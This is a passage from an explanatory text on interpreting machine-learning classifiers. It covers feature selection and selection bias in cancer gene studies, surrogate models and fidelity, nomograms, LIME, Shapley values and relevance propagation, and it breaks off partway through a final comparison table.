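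The retraining matters because removing a feature changes the weights of the others. In the earlier footer example, ten words that always occur together had a weight of 0.05 each, and an unrelated word had 0.1. Cutting everything below 0.1 in one step would remove the whole footer, even though its combined effect is larger than the unrelated word's. If the computer deletes the footer words one at a time and retrains after each deletion, the weights of the remaining footer words increase. When four are left, each has a weight of about 0.125 and ranks above the unrelated word.

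Guyon and colleagues assumed that the largest weights in an accurate classifier belong to the most informative features, but suppressors are counterexamples. In the heartbeat example, both channels have weights of the same size, so the procedure would not necessarily delete the heartbeat first. A gene unrelated to the disease can therefore survive to the end because it corrects another gene's reading. Guyon and colleagues did warn that the top-ranked genes may not be the most relevant individually and are useful only as a set.

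Their first test was to use the activity of 7,129 genes to tell two types of leukaemia apart. They had 38 patients for training and 34 for testing. To save time, they cut the list to 4,096 genes and then halved it at each step.

| Genes kept | Test patients misclassified (of 34) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7,129 | 5 | 85% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 71% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 94% |
| 64 | 2 | 94% |
| 16 | 0 | 100% |
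| 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 91% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% |
| 1 | 7 | 79% |

A person can easily read eight weights, and here the eight-gene classifier did better than the full one. But with only 34 patients, each one changes the score by about three percentage points, and the perfect scores are the best results from 14 list lengths tried on those same patients. A simpler method, which ranked each gene separately by how well it distinguished the two types, chose 16 genes, at most four of which were among the eight. A support vector machine trained on those 16 genes misclassified two patients.

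A short list of features can help a reader notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Guyon and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the samples in a colon cancer dataset, which covers 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. The top-ranked gene was one that is active in smooth muscle. Normal samples tend to contain more muscle than tumours do, so the classifier was apparently sorting tissues by muscle content. A reader who knows biology can spot this at the top of a ranked list, but would probably not have found it among 2,000 unsorted weights. When the researchers trained on all 62 samples, the muscle gene fell to 41st place and the reported accuracy rose to 100%.

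### An error rate that was too low

Guyon and colleagues estimated the 100% accuracy by leaving out one sample at a time, training on the other 61 and classifying the one left out. But they had already used all 62 samples to choose the genes, so each left-out sample had influenced the classifier it was used to test.

The effect can be large when there are many genes and few samples. If 2,000 independent genes have nothing to do with cancer, each will still typically have a correlation of about 0.13 with the diagnosis in 62 samples by chance, and the strongest will typically be above 0.4. If an analyst picks the strongest genes using all 62 samples and only then leaves one out, the chosen genes still happen to fit that sample.

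Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed this by shuffling the diagnoses of the colon samples 20 times. No classifier can do better than guessing on such data. Yet after recursive elimination, the leave-one-out error averaged close to zero with 128 genes and under 10% with eight. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, without the held-out samples, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, as expected from guessing.

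In their main test, which used the true diagnoses, they randomly split the colon samples in half 50 times and chose genes using only one half. The average error on the other half was lowest with 26 genes, at 17.5%. Some of that error came from training on only 31 samples. They estimated that with all 62 samples in training, the uncorrected method understated the error by 10 to 15 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate. The bias on the colon data almost vanished when they removed six samples with doubtful diagnoses, but they pointed out that removing the hard cases makes any classifier look good.

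The leukaemia table above does not have this particular problem, because the 34 test patients played no part in ranking the genes. The remedy for the colon data is to choose the genes again in every round, but Ambroise and McLachlan noted that each round will generally select a list with at most a few genes in common with the original one.

### Seventy genes and seventy others

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes that predicted whether a breast cancer would spread within five years. Other groups published lists for the same disease, but the lists hardly overlapped. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17. The groups had studied different patients with different equipment, which might have explained the small overlap.

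Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed these differences by using only van 't Veer's data and method. The data covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes. The method ranks each gene by its correlation with the outcome in 77 patients and keeps the top 70. They drew several random groups of 77 from the 96. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, but their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When they drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent studies, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share less than one gene on average, so the rankings contain real information, but most of each list depended on which patients were in the study.

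Ein-Dor and colleagues also built classifiers from genes further down the ranking. Seven other groups of 70 genes, including those ranked 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70. To check that this didn't depend on which patients they chose, they repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits. In over 70% of the splits, at least one lower-ranked group predicted as well as the top 70.

They attributed the result to the size of the correlations. About 1,234 genes were related to the outcome, and the leading ones had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. A gene's correlation typically shifts by about 0.1 from one group of 77 patients to another, which is enough to move the gene past hundreds of others with similar correlations. Even a gene ranked around 1,000th has some chance of reaching the top 70 in another study. In 2006, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated in *Thousands of samples are needed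 to generate a robust gene list* that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to share half their genes.

These studies are two decades old, but later work with more patients has supported their main finding. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight data sets to get 1,372 breast cancer samples. Even with 600 samples per list, two independently made lists shared only 16.6% of their genes on average. Yet with only 300 samples, the predictions from different lists agreed in up to 94.6% of cases. *Gene expression variation to predict 10-year survival in lymph-node-negative breast cancer* reports that a new list of 51 genes and van 't Veer's list worked about equally well on each other's patients. The new list failed on a third group's data, probably because many of its genes were missing there.

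Better optimisation doesn't remove the problem. Mori and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew which features determined the class. With ten candidate features, they raised the correlation between neighbouring features from 0.35 to 0.70. Every method, including the exact ones, became worse at picking the right features, yet the classifiers ranked new cases almost as well as before. An exact solver finds the list of features that best fits its training cases, and when several lists fit almost equally well, changing a few cases can change which list it chooses.

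A short list therefore shows which genes one classifier uses, but it is weak evidence about which genes matter in the disease. If a classifier uses eight genes, no other gene can directly change its decision. But a gene missing from the list may still be relevant to the disease, because a gene that predicts about equally well may have been chosen instead. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that the top 70 genes should not be treated as the main targets for new drugs. IL-6, for example, helps tumours survive but ranked 502nd.

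Analysts can measure this instability by repeating the whole selection on many random subsets of the data and counting how often each feature appears. A feature that appears almost every time is a better candidate for further study. One that appears rarely may still be important, particularly if the selection often picks a close substitute instead.

### When a few features are enough

Keeping only a few features can make a classifier much less accurate. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent and equally weak features, keeping only 100 raises the error from 5.7% to 30.9%, and keeping ten raises it to 43.7%. Getting the error down to 10% takes 657 features. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible lists of ten features in this example, and all are equally accurate, only slightly better than guessing.

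Suppose instead that ten independent features each separate the classes by one standard deviation and the other 990 contain no information. The combined separation is √10, or 3.16 standard deviations, as before, so the full classifier is again wrong 5.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only the ten informative features has the same error. In practice it would probably do better, because training would estimate ten weights instead of 1,000.

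The full classifier's accuracy is the same in both situations, so an analyst cannot use it to predict how much accuracy a short list of features will lose. The analyst can find out by training versions with fewer features and testing them on cases that were not used to choose the features.

When Ambroise and McLachlan did this for the two cancer data sets, the error stayed about the same until over 95% of the genes had been dropped and roughly 64 remained, and then it rose sharply. Many genes repeat the same information because their activity levels often rise and fall together. Dropping genes brought little of the improvement that Guyon and colleagues had seen on their single leukaemia test. A reader would still need some time to go through 64 weights, though far less than for 7,129.

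Medicine has much shorter lists that doctors can apply by hand. The Nottingham Prognostic Index for breast cancer is

0.2 × (tumour size in centimetres) + (lymph node stage, 1 to 3) + (tumour grade, 1 to 3)

A woman with a 2-centimetre, grade 2 tumour and no affected lymph nodes (stage 1) scores 0.4 + 2 + 1 = 3.4. *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis* describes a comparison in which van 't Veer's 70 genes predicted outcomes no better than this score.

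The three inputs contain more information than typical raw features, however. To grade a tumour, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and sums up the shape, arrangement and division of its cells in a single number. The pathologist has already done much of the reduction from many dimensions to a few, using judgement that the formula does not explain. A spam filter could be just as short if someone first read each email and graded it from 1 to 3 for how much it resembled a scam.

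## Can a simpler model stand in for the whole classifier?

Cutting the spam filter down to ten words produces a different filter. If the owner wants to keep the original, an analyst can train a second model, called a *surrogate model*, to imitate it and inspect that one instead. Engineers use the term differently, for a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that these emulators often add opacity.

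Making a readable surrogate takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 10,000 emails.
2. Run the classifier on each input and record its answer.
3. Train a readable model, such as a list of rules, a decision tree or a weighted sum, to predict those answers.
4. Compare the two models on inputs that played no part in step 3.

The share of these inputs on which the two models agree is the surrogate's *fidelity*. It doesn't depend on the true classes, so if the filter wrongly classifies an invoice as spam, a faithful surrogate does too. Some papers define fidelity differently. *ExplainReduce* (2025), for example, uses an average error, so lower is better.

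A readable model can be more accurate when it is trained on the classifier's answers instead of the true labels. Where spam and ordinary mail overlap, the true labels conflict, but the filter gives the same label to everything on one side of its boundary. Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2007), in *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines*, showed that ordinary rule learners can do better when trained on a support vector machine's labels than on the original ones.

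How large a surrogate has to be depends on its form. The two-message classifier has the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 4, and a rule such as "spam if 'winner' appears more than twice" can only cut parallel to an axis. If the test cases are spread evenly over a square from 0 to 4 on each axis, that rule has a fidelity of 75%. Ten rules, each with its own threshold on "winner" for a different range of "free", follow the line as a staircase and reach 97.5%. A hundred reach 99.75%. A weighted sum needs two weights and a constant to reach 100%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the general aim as minimising

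(disagreement with the classifier) + λ × (size of the surrogate)

where λ sets the price of size, and notes that surrogates with higher fidelity often grow until they are hard to read.

### Rules from the outputs, rules from the support vectors

*Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, 2008) sorts rule-extraction methods by the information they use. Some use only the classifier's predictions, so they work on any classifier. Others use its internal parts, such as the support vectors or the decision boundary.

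Any program that learns decision trees can build one that imitates the classifier. It finds the single question that best separates the classifier's two answers, divides the cases accordingly and repeats this within each group. Each split leaves fewer cases per branch, so after ten rounds of even splits, 10,000 emails leave about ten in each. Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik designed for neural networks in 1996, addresses this by generating artificial cases for branches that have too few and running the classifier on them. It draws the value of each feature separately, so an artificial email may combine words that never occur together. Trepan partly corrects for this by re-estimating the feature distributions within a branch when they differ significantly from those in the branch above.

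Methods that use the support vectors have more information, but they become impractical with fewer features. SVM+Prototypes, from 2002, finds the centre of the training cases that the classifier puts in one class. It then draws a box with one corner at the support vector farthest from that centre. If every corner falls in the same class, the box becomes a rule, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. If not, the method divides the cases into smaller clusters and tries again. A rule for the spam filter would have limits on all 1,899 words, and its box would have 2^1899 corners to check. The rules can also overlap or leave gaps, so that a new email gets two answers or none.

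Fung and colleagues (2005) devised a method for linear classifiers only. It fits a box under the boundary with one corner touching it, turns the box into a rule, and repeats this in the regions left over. In the two-message example, the ordinary side of the boundary is a triangle, and the largest such box is the square from 0 to 2 on each axis, which covers half of it. With d features and equal weights, the largest box covers d!/d^d of the corresponding region, which is 22% with three features and 0.04% with ten. Here too, every rule includes every feature. Martens and Huysmans concluded in a 2008 overview that no known method for extracting rules from support vector machines could flexibly handle high-dimensional data, on which these classifiers do especially well.

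The same overview applies two output-only methods to a public data set of German loan applicants. One of them, the rule learner RIPPER, imitated a support vector machine with five rules for rejecting an applicant, and accepted everyone else. A loan officer could apply these rules in a minute. The first rejects applicants who have an overdrawn account and rent their home. The fifth rejects people aged 28 or under who have less than 200 Deutschmarks in the account and want a new car.

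The fourth rule rejects anyone not covered by the first three who has never borrowed or has repaid every loan on time. No lender would expect that, and Martens and colleagues point out that such rules can keep a model out of use. But we can't tell from the list whether the support vector machine behaves this way or the rule is a shortcut produced by RIPPER. Someone with access to the original model could check by changing the credit history in a few dozen applications and running them again. The overview gives neither the accuracy nor the fidelity of the five rules, so it is unclear how closely they match the original.

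Five rules would not describe the spam filter well, because plain rules are bad at expressing totals. The condition "at least five of these ten words" takes 252 rules, one for each set of five words. Trepan can put such a condition into a single split, which helps when features add up. It helps much less when they interact, as in the earlier classifier whose answer is the sign of a product of features that are each 1 or −1. There, a rule that leaves out any feature covers equal numbers of both classes, so each rule has to name them all. Describing one class takes four rules with three features, 512 with ten and 524,288 with twenty. A tree learner may fail to find even a first split, because no single feature separates the classes at all.

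### Nomograms

A nomogram is a printed chart with a scale for each feature, on which a reader looks up points, adds them and converts the total to a risk. For a linear classifier, the points are the weight times the feature, so the chart is exact. *Explaining Support Vector Machines* (Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to kernels. It replaced each feature's scale with a coloured bar and added a coloured rectangle for each pair of features.

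Such a chart can show the squared dot product exactly. Terms in its expansion that involve one feature go into the bars, and terms that involve two go into the rectangles. No term involves three, however many features there are. If the kernel is the cube of the dot product and there are three features, the expansion also contains 6x₁x₂x₃x′₁x′₂x′₃, which no bar or rectangle can show. Van Belle and colleagues collect all such terms in a *rest term* and leave it out.

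With a Gaussian kernel there is always a rest term once there are three features. Write a₁ for (x₁ − x′₁)²/2σ², and likewise a₂ and a₃. The similarity is exp(−a₁ − a₂ − a₃), and the part that involves all three features works out as

−(1 − exp(−a₁)) × (1 − exp(−a₂)) × (1 − exp(−a₃))

If each a is 0.01, the similarity is 0.97 and the rest term is about a millionth. If each a is 1, the similarity is 0.05 but the chart gives 0.30. For a case very far from the support vector, the similarity is 0 but the chart gives 1. The approximation is therefore accurate only when the kernel is wide compared with the distances between cases.

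The experiments support this. In the two-circles data, each class lies on its own circle and a third feature is irrelevant. The checkerboard data has nine blocks and also has one irrelevant feature.

| Data | Kernel | Cases given the same class by chart and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two circles | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 41% |
| Two circles | Gaussian, σ = 8 | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Gaussian, σ = 2.8 | 56% |
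| Checkerboard | Polynomial, degree 4 | 99% |
| Diabetes, 7 features | Gaussian, σ = 8 | 100% |
| German credit, 3 features | Polynomial, degree 3 | 99% |

Both classifiers for the two circles put every test case in the right class, but only one can be shown on a chart. Van Belle and colleagues suggest choosing the wider kernel when several do about equally well. This helps whoever trains the classifier, but someone inspecting a finished one has to work with the kernel it already has. Even the trainer doesn't always have a choice. On data shaped like a Swiss roll, only a narrow kernel was accurate, and no setting gave a usable chart.

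Even an accurate chart can mislead someone who reads one part of it alone. In the three-feature credit model, the bar for loan length shows that longer loans count against an applicant. For one applicant, lengthening the loan from 35 to 50 months lowered the score on that bar by 0.84 points. But it added 0.73 points in the rectangle for length and account balance and 0.89 in the one for length and amount, so the longer loan made the applicant look more creditworthy overall. A bar and a rectangle can also cancel each other out, so a strongly coloured feature may have no effect.

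The chart needs 6 bars and 15 rectangles for the six-feature version of the credit model. For the spam filter, it would need a rectangle for each of the 1.8 million pairs of words, so it suits classifiers with a handful of features.

### Fitting a sum to the scores

An analyst can fit an *additive model* to the classifier's scores instead of using rectangles. The model gives each feature its own weight or curve and adds up the results. Its size grows only in proportion to the number of features, and fitting it doesn't require the classifier's internal formulas. Each weight or curve represents something like that feature's average effect.

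That average can describe something the classifier never does. Suppose a filter gives 0.5 to emails that contain both "free" and "winner" and −0.5 to all others, and that the four combinations are equally common. The best-fitting sum is

0.5 × free + 0.5 × winner − 0.75

where each word counts 1 if present and 0 if absent. This gives 0.25 when both words are present, −0.25 when one is, and −0.75 when neither is. The class is right every time, so fidelity is 100%. Yet according to the surrogate, adding "free" always raises the score by 0.5, while in the filter it does nothing unless "winner" is there too.

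The mismatch appears when we compare scores instead of classes. R², the usual measure, is 0.67 here. It would be 1 if the surrogate reproduced the classifier's scores exactly and 0 if it did no better than always giving their average.

SLIM, a method from 2020, handles such cases by growing a small tree and fitting a separate sum in each branch. In the example, splitting on "winner" makes the match exact, because "free" adds 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of reading random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the forest predicted a number, SLIM matched its predictions best overall. Where a plain linear model did about as well, it was a simpler choice. With many interacting features, though, SLIM's tree would have to grow larger, like any other tree.

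### What a fidelity figure leaves open

Suppose the filter flags 2 emails in 100. A surrogate that never flags anything has a fidelity of 98%. Measuring fidelity separately for flagged and unflagged emails shows that the surrogate agrees with the filter on all of the unflagged emails and none of the flagged ones. Overall fidelity means little without the score of a surrogate that always gives the same answer for comparison.

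The number of test cases also limits how closely a surrogate can be shown to match the classifier. If the two agree on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. For a filter that handles a million emails a day, that is up to 10,000 disagreements a day. This bound holds only for emails from the same source as the test cases.

Fidelity can fall sharply outside the training range. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 within that range and 0.29 for the lowest tenth of incomes. For the highest tenth it was again about 0.65, but there the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, whereas in the middle range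 it was clearly worse. Fidelity alone therefore did not show which model was more accurate.

A surrogate can also copy most of a model's behaviour but miss the part that makes the model accurate. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data and 0.67 for the surrogate. These are small demonstrations with networks that predict amounts, but the reasoning isn't specific to networks.

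Testing a surrogate on random points from the whole input space would be misleading, because a Gaussian classifier gives the same class almost everywhere in that space. A surrogate that always gave that class would have a fidelity near 100%. It makes more sense to test on cases close to those the classifier will receive, including some that a spammer might try, and to report fidelity separately for each group. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Surrogates fitted around a single case can also be unreliable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the fidelity of linear and ordinary tree versions fell steeply as the networks they imitated became more complex.

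Matching answers are also weak evidence that two models reach them for the same reasons. Mairhöfer and colleagues checked whether each surrogate used the same variables as the forest, over 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets. When the task was to predict a class, the strongest method overall on the real data built rules from the forest's trees. But in the simulations, the method that came closest to using the same variables as the forest picked out its most typical tree. They conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest.

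### If the surrogate is good enough, why keep the original?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a readable model makes the original unnecessary if it computes exactly the same thing, and otherwise gives some wrong explanations. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong. She therefore wants people to build readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions.

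Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong if taken literally. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any random forest into a single decision tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. This hardly weakens her argument, because a short tree can replace the forest, and one with a million branches is too large for anyone to understand.

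A surrogate that sometimes disagrees with the classifier can still be useful, because anyone who can run both models can see which decisions differ. If the two agree on 90% of loan applications, a bank could use the surrogate's rules to explain those decisions and send the other 10% to a person. But the bank can't tell from matching answers whether the models agree for the same reasons, and for a rejected applicant this is the more serious doubt.

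Martens and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from high fidelity. They wrote that if the rules and the fidelity are satisfactory, a user may decide that the support vector machine has been explained well enough and keep using it. The reason to keep it would be accuracy. If the filter is wrong on 5% of emails and a surrogate disagrees with it on 4%, the surrogate's error rate could be anything from 1% to 9%, because with two classes exactly one of the models is right in each disagreement. To find out which model is more accurate on a set of 10,000 emails, the owner only needs to check the 400 disagreements by hand and see which model is right more often.

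Rudin expects the readable model to do well in such a contest, at least when the features are meaningful. She reports that in a project on New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and fixing the data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. That is a fair complaint, and anyone who wants to keep an opaque model should have to justify it, but it doesn't show that the readable model always wins. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally weak features, a model that uses only a few of them is much less accurate, and Rudin accepts that some applications may need a black box, though she had not encountered one.

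Her argument is weakest for people who don't own the classifier. A defendant, a journalist or a regulator may be unable to replace it, however good the alternative. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict this about as well. But companies have little reason to sell three rules, and she sees no solution to this except policy.

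Outsiders who study such a program may have only a surrogate to work with, and COMPAS also shows how that can go wrong. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race among the features, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with those two features. If the score follows a curve in age, a linear model can't fit it exactly. Because race is correlated with age, the model can reduce its error by giving race a weight, even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

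## How far can the reasons given for one decision be trusted?

A rejected loan applicant rarely needs to understand the bank's whole model. She wants to know why it rejected her. An *attribution* answers by dividing the score of one case among its features, and for a linear classifier the division is simple arithmetic. Feature j contributes

w_j × (its value in this case − its average value)

and the contributions add up to the case's score minus the average score. In the two-message example, both words average 2 and the average score is zero. A message at (4, 1) scores 0.5, of which "free" contributes 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 and "winner" contributes 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5.

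Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define two properties that together allow only one way to divide a linear classifier's score among its features. An attribution method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the case's score minus the average score of chosen comparison cases. It is *linear* if, whenever the score is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. In a linear classifier, that function is w_j times the feature's value, and completeness then fixes the feature's contribution.

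The result still depends on the comparison cases. If we compare the message with the ordinary one at (1, 1) instead of the average, "free" contributes 1.5 and "winner" contributes nothing. Both answers are correct, but they explain the score relative to different cases. A bank may likewise give a rejected applicant different reasons depending on whether it compares her with all applicants or only with accepted ones. An exact attribution also describes only the score, so a suppressor gets a contribution like any other feature.

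### Ten reasons out of a thousand

People usually see only the features that contribute most to a decision. If 1,000 features contribute equally, a list of ten accounts for 1% of the score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) concede that when hundreds or thousands of features matter, no one can be expected to understand a prediction, even if they can see every weight.

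A short list of the largest contributions can look more complete than it is, because contributions usually vary within a case. In the earlier example with 1,000 weak features, if each has a weight of 1, an average positive case scores 50 above the overall average. Its ten largest contributions typically add up to about 27, more than half of that 50, but its ten most negative contributions add up to about −26. Over all the features, contributions total roughly 424 in favour and 374 against, so the list covers about 6% of what counted in favour. If we set the ten listed features to their averages, the score falls to about 23 and the class stays the same.

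An honest explanation would print these totals beside the list. For a linear classifier that is easy, because every contribution is known.

### LIME

A Gaussian kernel leaves no weights on words to multiply. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, avoids the problem by fitting a small linear surrogate around a single case. For an email, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of versions of the email, deleting a random selection of its words from each.
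2. Run the classifier on every version.
3. Give each version the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Pick at most K words and fit a weighted sum of them to the classifier's outputs, with the heavier versions counting more.

The K weights are the explanation. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. But it varies the email only by removing words, so it cannot show that a filter flagged the email because a reassuring word was missing.

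In their best-known text example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel to tell newsgroup posts on Christianity from those on atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of its prediction for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

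The same classifier was right on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects (819 pages for each), which supports the diagnosis. After the researchers removed many of the words that would not generalize and retrained the classifier, it got 69.0% of the web pages right, although its accuracy on newsgroup posts fell to 88.6%. The explanation had therefore revealed a fault that held-out accuracy had not shown. The researchers later asked people to choose between the two classifiers with the help of such explanations.

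The newsgroup classifier suits LIME because a few header words had a large effect. The researchers tested LIME's faithfulness on models that also suit it, logistic regression models and decision trees trained to use at most ten features for any case. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models whose true explanation is short, but not that it is faithful to a kernel classifier that combines hundreds of words.

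Suppose instead that an email has 60 words, each of which adds 0.1 to the filter's score, and LIME can list only ten. Because the words matter equally, chance decides which ones it lists, and the lists from two runs share fewer than two words on average. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives less weight to versions of the email that differ more from the original. Drawing more versions helps when some words matter much more than others, but not when they all matter equally.

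The ten weights would be wrong too. LIME randomly chooses how many words to keep and then which ones, so a version that keeps one word has probably kept many others. The weights of the listed words therefore include some of the effect of the fifty words left off the list. If the neighbourhood is wide enough for all versions to count about equally, each listed word gets a weight of about 0.52 instead of 0.1, and the ten together account for about 86% of the variation in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the local model fits the sampled versions, but here that figure would make a list that omits five-sixths of the reasons look nearly complete.

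### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Applying it to a classifier requires a function v(S), the score when only the features in the set S are available. When the features are added one at a time in some order, adding feature j changes v by some amount. The *Shapley value* of j is the average of this change over all possible orders.

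The filter in the earlier example gives 0.5 to emails containing both "free" and "winner" and −0.5 to all others. For an email with both words, the first word added doesn't change the score and the second raises it by 1, so each word gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. Shapley proved that for any given v, no other division has all four of these properties: the parts add up to the total, a feature that never changes v gets zero, interchangeable features get equal amounts, and the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions.

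Calculating the values directly means finding v for every subset of features, and 1,899 words have more than 10^571 subsets. Most software samples some of the subsets instead. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, show that a Gaussian kernel makes sampling unnecessary. The kernel is a product with one factor per feature:

K(x, x′) = exp(−(x₁ − x′₁)²/2σ²) × … × exp(−(xₙ − x′ₙ)²/2σ²)

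The PKeX-Shapley method removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1. So v(S) is the usual weighted sum over the support vectors, except that each similarity is the product of only the factors for the features in S.

The Gaussian version of the two-message classifier gives the message at (4, 1) a score of 0.07. The value of v is 0.61 with "free" alone, −0.88 with "winner" alone, and zero with neither. If "free" arrives first it adds 0.61, and if it arrives second it adds 0.07 + 0.88 = 0.95, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.78. The same steps give "winner" −0.71. These two large values nearly cancel, which a reader would not suspect from the score alone.

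With many features, the saving comes from a fact about products. For three factors z₁, z₂ and z₃,

(1 + z₁s)(1 + z₂s)(1 + z₃s) = 1 + (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)s + (z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃)s² + z₁z₂z₃s³

Each coefficient on the right adds up the products for all subsets of one size. These sums are enough to compute the Shapley value, because the weight it gives a subset depends only on the subset's size. A computer can multiply out the brackets one at a time without listing the subsets. For d features and n support vectors, computing all the attributions for one case takes a number of steps proportional to d²n. A spam filter with 1,899 words and 1,000 support vectors would need some multiple of 3.6 billion steps, which is practical.

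Mohammadi and colleagues timed the method on artificial data with 50 features and 1,000 cases. It took just over two seconds per case, while methods that sampled 500 subsets took around 30 seconds. They also compared sampled values with the exact ones, using the same v for both, and added up the relative errors of all the features. With 50 features, the total was above 9 for 200 sampled subsets (about 18% per feature), above 1 for 10,000 subsets (about 2%), and about 0.05 for 100,000. They conclude that sampling is unreliable in high dimensions. Errors of 2% would satisfy most readers, but the number of samples needed rises steeply, and 50 features is far fewer than 1,899.

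The method works only with product kernels. The kernel (x·x′ + 1)² adds the features together before squaring, so it does not qualify.

### Why the slope of the score misleads

The easiest explanation of a curved classifier to compute is its gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature increases. With a Gaussian kernel, the gradient can give the wrong direction for changing the classification. The score is a sum of bumps centred on the support vectors, positive for one class and negative for the other. In the two-message example, it peaks near 1 at the spam message (3, 3). A message at (4, 4) scores 0.37. The score falls fastest towards (5, 5), where it is 0.02, and keeps shrinking towards zero further out, but the message is still classified as spam. The boundary lies in the opposite direction, on the far side of the peak.

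Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, remove the bumps without moving the boundary. Write P for the weighted similarity to all the spam support vectors and N for the same total over the ordinary ones, and add the constant b to P if it is positive or its size to N if it is negative. The original score is P − N. Their new score is

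g(x) = 2σ² × (log P − log N)

which is also positive when P is larger and negative when N is. For the two messages with σ = 1, it works out as 4(x₁ + x₂ − 4), a plain linear score. The message at (10, 10), which the original classifier scored below 10⁻²¹, now gets 64.

The method computes g as a three-layer neural network. The first layer has one unit for each pair of opposite support vectors, and each unit gives a linear score showing which side of the pair's dividing surface the case is on. The second layer takes a smoothed maximum over the spam support vectors, and the third takes a smoothed minimum over the ordinary ones. To explain a decision, the method works backwards through the layers, which is called *relevance propagation*. It divides the output among the pairs according to how much each one determined it, then divides each pair's share among the features as in the linear case.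 For the message at (4, 1), there is only one pair, and "free" gets 8 and "winner" gets −4. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

Bley and colleagues tested explanations by removing features, starting with those an explanation ranked highest, and filling the gaps with values that fitted the remaining features. After each removal they recorded 1 if the class was unchanged and −1 if it had flipped. A good explanation flips the class early, so a lower average is better. An average of zero means that the original class survived half of the steps. They used eleven data sets, including these six:

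| Data | Gradient × feature value | Removing one feature at a time | Shapley values from ten random orders | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound images | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.354 |
| Wine quality | 0.460 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Car ratings | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
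| Catalysts | −0.043 | −0.186 | −0.040 | −0.116 |

Relevance propagation came first on six of the eleven and second on two, though one of the six wins, on the breast cancer measurements, is far too small to mean anything. The clearest gains were on images and with narrow kernels, where the bumps are worst. Using g instead of the original score improved even the simple gradient method on every data set, which supports the diagnosis. The comparison with Shapley values is weaker because ten random orders give only a rough estimate of them, and exact values might perform differently.

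### One message, six explanations

The message at (4, 1) is simple enough to explain by hand in several ways. The Gaussian classifier is the same throughout, with a score of 0.07.

| Method | "free" | "winner" |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 0.69 | 0.07 |
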